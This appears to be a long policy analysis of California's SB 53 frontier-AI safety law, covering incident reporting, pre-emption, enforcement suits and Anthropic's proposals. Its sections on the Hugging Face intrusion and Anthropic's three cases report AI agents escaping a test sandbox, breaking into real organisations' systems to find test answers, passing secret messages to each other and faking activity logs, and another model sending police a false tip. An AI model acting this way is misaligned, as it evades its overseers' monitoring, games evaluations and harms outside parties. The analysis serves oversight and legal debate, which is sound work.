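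An incident report has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use. The trade associations complained that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, but it can file without them and amend the report later. The weakness is that SB 53 doesn't give the office any power to demand more detail. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report this short would leave open about the July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice and whether it had seen warning signs.

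The public can also report incidents, as the California report had recommended for the models' users. The office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public.

Incident reports are as confidential as employees' whistleblower reports. The state can share them with the same parts of government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The office must produce yearly anonymised totals, as the Attorney General must for whistleblower reports. In July, the committee's staff argued that other decision-makers could overlook serious risks if only one agency saw the reports. They relied on the California report's point that incident data narrows the gap between what industry and government know. The staff described the yearly report as a public summary, though the law only requires the office to send it to the Legislature and the governor. It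 may contain very little, because there are few frontier developers and few events qualify.

### The federal route, the local bar and CalCompute

The California report recommended that states leave room for comparable federal rules. Under SB 53, the emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to or stricter than California's, but it doesn't have to require any report to California.

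To use this route, a developer declares its intent to the office. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with California's, and failing to meet it violates California law. This matters most for federal guidance, which is normally voluntary but would become enforceable by the state's Attorney General if a developer opted into it. The route covers only incident reports, so a developer that used it would still have to send California its summaries of internal risks.

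Committee staff thought the clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. The federal government would first have to write a standard that could be designated under the clause. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive AI law.

SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The California report had urged states to align their rules, and this provision applies the same idea within the state. Cities can still regulate other matters, such as how their own departments use chatbots.

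The last addition, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, came from SB 1047 and so predates the California report. A 14-member consortium must send the Legislature a plan by 1 January 2027 covering the cluster's cost, its governance and who could use it. This part of the law takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

### Models used inside the company

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives to the office in writing. The committee's staff justified this requirement by citing the California report's advice that oversight is critical for "internal testing and safety controls" as well as for a model's outputs.

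The July 2025 bill would have required developers to publish the assessments on their websites, with redactions. Under the law, the public sees neither the assessments nor the summaries sent to the emergency office, where only people with a specific need to know may read them. The clause that lets the office forward incident reports to the Legislature and the federal government doesn't mention the summaries. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could design a pathogen, the office might therefore be unable to share it with federal agencies, which could judge it much better. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing in this way, because they think internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information about threats to national security.

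In September, the trade associations still objected that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them. They quoted the California report's advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, but that advice was about publication, and the new text had already made the summaries confidential. The security worry is fair, though, because one state office will hold several companies' accounts of how their most powerful models could go wrong.

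A bigger problem is that the duty applies to "any assessment" a company makes. SB 53 requires the company's framework to describe how it approaches internal risks, but sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly the company assesses them. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a duty rewards a company for assessing less.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an isolated environment and with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

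Public accounts report no deaths or injuries, which rules out the weight theft and loss of control categories because both require death or injury. Catastrophic harm is almost as easy to rule out. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the kinds of conduct it covers, but the financial harm would have to exceed $1 billion, and Arnold and Llerena describe it as limited.

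That leaves deception, and the outcome there depends on three conditions.

One requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A later investigation by METR, the evaluation nonprofit, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. These findings make deception much more plausible, though it still matters whether the false logs were meant to fool OpenAI's monitoring or something else, such as the test's scoring.

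The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported. The article said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not planned for an attack on a real business. If they were right, the exclusion doesn't apply.

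The hardest condition is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that this one did, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk and the incident was far from causing mass injury. But there is a reasonable case that it did, since unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control are both on the law's list of dangerous conduct, and these agents did both at once. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI's risk assessments from before and after the break-in would be the best evidence. If the company counts its tests as internal use, it may have sent summaries of those assessments to the emergency office, where the public can't read them.

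State officials decided that the law didn't apply. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later told the site that SB 53 is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". At the same hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said he couldn't yet give a legal classification because the company was still investigating, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Twenty days had passed since OpenAI's announcement, so if the incident was reportable, the 15-day deadline had already expired.

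Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing that SB 53 had "gaping holes". She overstated one of them by applying the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to loss of control, for which a single injury is enough. Her main point still holds, because the law can fail to cover a very costly attack that injures nobody.

The September 2025 amendments probably determined the outcome. Under the 8 July wording, OpenAI could have disputed whether Hugging Face's losses were damage to property, but it would have struggled to explain away the faked logs.

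Weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The clause on newly crossed thresholds would have made this reportable, but lawmakers cut it in September 2025, so OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities", KQED reported, but did not say whether any of them were Californian. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for more information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and the state sued the company in November.

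By August, OpenAI was asking California to toughen the law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Any fix to California's four-part definition may also be needed in New York and Illinois, because Arnold and Llerena found the same definition in those states' laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concluded that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

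### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model took part in a hacking exercise run with an outside partner. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

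The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected as much, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

The legal case for reporting is weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic says that none of the models tried to copy itself out or escape on purpose, and it reports no injuries. The losses it describes, such as stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data, are far below the catastrophic level.

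The incidents would not qualify as loss of control under SB 53 because no one was injured, and it is also debatable whether Anthropic lost control at all. The company sees them mainly as operational failures, because the models were doing their assigned task under a false belief that Anthropic had created. That explanation fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well than the other two cases, because in those runs the model knew the system was real. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so the question might have remained open even under the July 2025 wording, which included property damage.

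Anthropic says the models reasoned openly about what they were doing, and it reports no attempt to mislead the company. One model planted harmful software where outsiders' systems would run it, but only deception of the company counts. Transcripts showing that a model had hidden its actions from Anthropic would change this analysis. Anthropic was arranging for METR to review the transcripts, and repeated the plan a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

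SB 53 may not require a report of one incident because of the model involved. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models was "non frontier". If she meant that its training took less than 10^26 operations, the law encourages a report but does not require one, however serious the incident. She raised the possibility of lowering the threshold.

Anthropic says it notified its testing partner, the three affected organisations and the operators of a software registry that one model had misused. In its account, the company doesn't mention notifying California or any other government.

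Another limit of the reporting duty is that the deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic discovered an April incident only in late July, after OpenAI's public description of its own failure led Anthropic to look for incidents. The affected organisations Anthropic had contacted hadn't noticed anything either. If OpenAI had instead filed a confidential report with the emergency office, SB 53 would have let the office forward it to other parts of government, but not to Anthropic.

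## Compliance, enforcement and Anthropic's new proposal since December 2025

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Each large developer posts its framework on its own website. The state doesn't approve the frameworks or keep a public register of them, so advocacy groups and journalists do much of the checking. Their first prominent complaint was about OpenAI.

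### Anthropic's two rulebooks

In its December post, Anthropic wrote that the new framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. The framework also explains how Anthropic sorts models into tiers by capability, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Much of this grew out of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains separate and voluntary.

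The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a breach of the compliance framework, but not for a breach of the voluntary policy alone.

The two documents also cover different dangers. By July 2026, Anthropic listed three areas where the Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, including AI research. Its list for the compliance framework included cyberattacks and nuclear weapons but not automated research.

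An Anthropic employee who believes that the company ignored a commitment on cyberattacks can report a violation of law, but one who believes that it ignored its threshold for automated research may be able to report only a breach of company policy.

Anthropic may keep the documents separate simply because it revises its voluntary policy often and wants to do so without legal review each time. The separation also means that Anthropic decides which of its promises the state can enforce.

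Anthropic made its first 2026 revision to the voluntary policy in February. By July it was publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its threat models, safeguards and decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying its models. It shares the reports with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect board members, and outside parties can review them. SB 53 doesn't require public reports of this kind.

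The compliance framework seems to have changed less. Anthropic's July 2026 description of it mentions harmful manipulation, which the December summary did not. SB 53 is an unlikely reason for the addition, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list manipulation. The European Union's code of practice does list manipulation, and Anthropic uses the framework for "other regulatory requirements" as well as California's.

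In its December post, Anthropic also restated its July 2025 proposal as a framework for federal legislation and added a ban on punishing employees who raise concerns. The framework still did not require companies to report incidents, although Anthropic praised SB 53 for doing so in the same post. If Congress had enacted the framework and overridden state law, companies would have had fewer duties than under SB 53.

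### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, which calls for safeguards against misbehavior by models at that risk level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026).

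OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his summary, a company must "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

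The case shows one difficulty with enforcing rules that companies write themselves. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, so a court would have to decide what an ambiguous sentence in a corporate policy meant. The law's good-faith exception wouldn't resolve this, because it covers false statements, not breaches of the framework. But a vague sentence still gives the company a defence, and OpenAI could later rewrite the sentence and publish the new version with a reason. The July 2025 bill's requirement for "specific detail" would have helped.

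The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. The investigation he discussed concerned sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated of people without their consent, a harm that SB 53 does not cover.

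### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's first major case against a frontier developer over safety testing arose from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

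California Attorney General Bonta brought his two claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, not under SB 53, according to the caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same two claims. Consistent with this, Bonta asked for the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

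SB 53 could still enter the case. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can prove an unlawful practice by showing that the defendant broke another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. If one of those policies is the framework that OpenAI must follow under SB 53, the same conduct could also violate SB 53.

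Bonta has good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, while he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. The state's emergency office had also already said that the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for an incident report, which would have weakened any claim that OpenAI should have filed one. Penalties under the older laws may not be smaller either. At $2,500 per violation, it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million, but California courts can count each misleading communication separately, and a company of OpenAI's size makes many public statements.

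Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Under SB 53, OpenAI had no duty to report any of these incidents unless one killed or injured someone or met the law's narrow condition for deception. The state learned the number through its own investigation rather than through SB 53 reports.

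Stanciuc lists some of the other cases in the complaint. Agents got into RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and took data from Australian government websites. In another case they gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its own passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

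Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 53 would not have helped him much, because it gives him no express power to demand unredacted documents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quoted him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. The first point has some merit, because Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records, but it supports wider enforcement more than it supports leaving OpenAI alone.

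Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so private groups have also turned to other laws. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a lawsuit in which a public interest law nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the Hugging Face attack.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, went further in November and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Their pleading, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), covers Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's agents. It cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and that Claude got past a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia.

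The groups seek a court order, not damages. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property themselves, because they are private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law. They also quote Anthropic, which told prospective shareholders that month that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. That counts against the idea in Anthropic's 2024 letters that liability or insurance could give developers the right incentives.

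### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

By the time of the break-in, Anthropic had already asked for stricter rules than those in SB 53. In June 2026 it published its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government. The table compares the framework with the company's proposal from a year earlier and SB 53.

| | Anthropic, July 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
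| Computing threshold | No figure | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Financial threshold | Examples: $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | More than $500 million in revenue, for the main duties | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; misaligned autonomy | Its definition of catastrophic risk | A definition in line with SB 53's, with four priorities: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research |
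| Regular risk reports | None | Confidential summaries of internal risks, normally every three months | Public, every six months |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, with a wider definition of weight theft |
| Outside evaluation | None | Developer discloses the extent of it | Mandatory, with a published review |
| Power to block a model | None | None | Recommended, with several options |
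| Penalties | No sum; 30 days to correct a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | No sum; rising with repeated violations and global revenue |

A company can meet the new thresholds through either revenue or spending, a point the 2025 proposal left unclear. The invented company Alder, which has few sales but spends $1.5 billion on research, would therefore have every duty, while SB 53 gives it only the basic ones. Cedar, whose largest model falls below SB 53's computing threshold, would also be covered if enough of its revenue or spending came from AI. Birch, with $300 million in revenue, would lose even the basic duties it has in California. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta among the companies covered.

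Anthropic's new proposal takes its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, whose drafters had borrowed a revenue threshold from Anthropic a year earlier. It also takes most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which is a weaker choice. Companies would have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, as Arnold and Llerena later recommended. But they would still have to report loss of control only if it caused death or injury, and deception only if it demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the proposal about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Under its wording, as under California's, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack.

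The deadline would be harder to evade because the 15 days would start when a developer discovered either an incident or facts that would make a reasonable person believe one had happened. A company couldn't delay reporting until it finished its own investigation. OpenAI's representative told the Assembly in August that the company was doing roughly that.

Anthropic would also require companies to secure the whole environment where they develop models, test its defences and describe it in detail to a government agency on request. SB 53 does not go that far. It requires a company's framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, but securing the weights would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment.

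### Evaluators and the power to block

The largest addition is independent evaluation. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company to examine its models and publish a review. A developer could stop the evaluator from revealing confidential information but not from criticising the company.

Six months is a short time to develop a profession of AI evaluators. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030, and opponents still got the requirement removed. Anthropic acknowledged that a mature body of evaluators doesn't exist. It suggested public or pooled funding, licences and, eventually, a government office that could do evaluations itself. It also worried that companies would choose the most lenient evaluator, so it suggested that an agency could rate evaluators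 and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

Anthropic was less definite about blocking models. It wrote that there should ultimately be "a way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but offered options instead of a single design, and said that governments could start with a lighter approach. In the main option, an agency could act in four situations:

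1. The developer hasn't completed and published its system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also proposed that the agency couldn't act on its own judgement of the risk and might have to go to court for any remedy, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers.

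That last limit would protect companies from officials who hold a grudge or misunderstand the technology. It would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed or played down, even if the agency's experts had spotted it. The scheme's quality would therefore depend on the evaluators, which Anthropic admits are its least developed part.

Even so, the 2026 framework is very different from what Anthropic wanted in July 2025, which was for enforcement to focus on deliberate lies. It is closer to SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic had objected that nobody yet knew the right standard for that bill. The framework partly answers this objection by giving the first judgement to the developer and an outside expert.

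### Why Anthropic asked for more

Anthropic's stated reason was that it expected AI to improve rapidly over the following months and wanted governance to "keep pace". The Next Web reported that the company also pointed to its Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In 2025 the case for rules on catastrophic risk had rested largely on forecasts and staged tests. Mythos Preview could already do something dangerous at scale, though Anthropic had used it to find the flaws so that people could fix them.

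The Next Web called the timing deliberate and gave other reasons for it. Anthropic was preparing to go public and was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. Congress was negotiating over whether to override state AI laws. These circumstances may explain why the framework came out in June, but they explain its contents less well, because a company that mainly wanted to reassure investors would have little reason to propose fines linked to its own global revenue.

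Two of the changes follow up on requests that Anthropic made when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The computing threshold would be one-tenth of California's. An agency would also review the coverage criteria every year and could make some rules, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California report, will become its chief global affairs officer. The appointment came after SB 53 became law, so it is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the report.

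### New York's version

New York has adopted some of SB 53's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to the Californian law. The amendments dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which had been the bill's most demanding provision. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

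New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Its law, which applies from January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A company covered by both laws will have to file in New York twelve days before its California deadline, so the shorter period may become the standard in practice.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, including the conditions that kept the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53. New York will receive reports sooner than California, but about the same few kinds of event.

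### The threat of pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law on the same subject. Bonta had opposed one attempt to pre-empt state AI laws in several letters to Congress, and the Senate voted to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the larger threat to SB 53 is an act of Congress. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that members were negotiating a deal that would trade pre-emption for legislation on online safety.

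Anthropic's position on federal pre-emption hardened. In 2025 it preferred a single national standard and defended state laws mainly as a fallback. In June 2026 it wrote that Congress should not override state law unless it enacts a regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic was proposing. A federal copy of SB 53 would not meet that condition, because it would include neither independent evaluation nor the power to block a model. Anthropic would also limit pre-emption to the specific functions Congress took over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and leave matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

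Anthropic added that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law. OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite position in August 2025, when it asked Newsom to have California accept a safety agreement with a federal agency as compliance.

Members of Congress proposed several frontier AI bills in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The administration has relied on voluntary measures, which don't displace SB 53. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, while the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly expanding an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

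The courts could do more damage to AI transparency laws than Congress. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the requirement violates the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country, even if the company loses.

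SB 53 may be more vulnerable to that argument than the law SpaceXAI is attacking. The list of data sources that law requires comes close to the "purely factual and uncontroversial" information that the California report advised legislators to ask for. But SB 53 also asks large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. SB 53's strongest defence is that it lets companies decide what those assessments contain, which is also the feature its critics like least.
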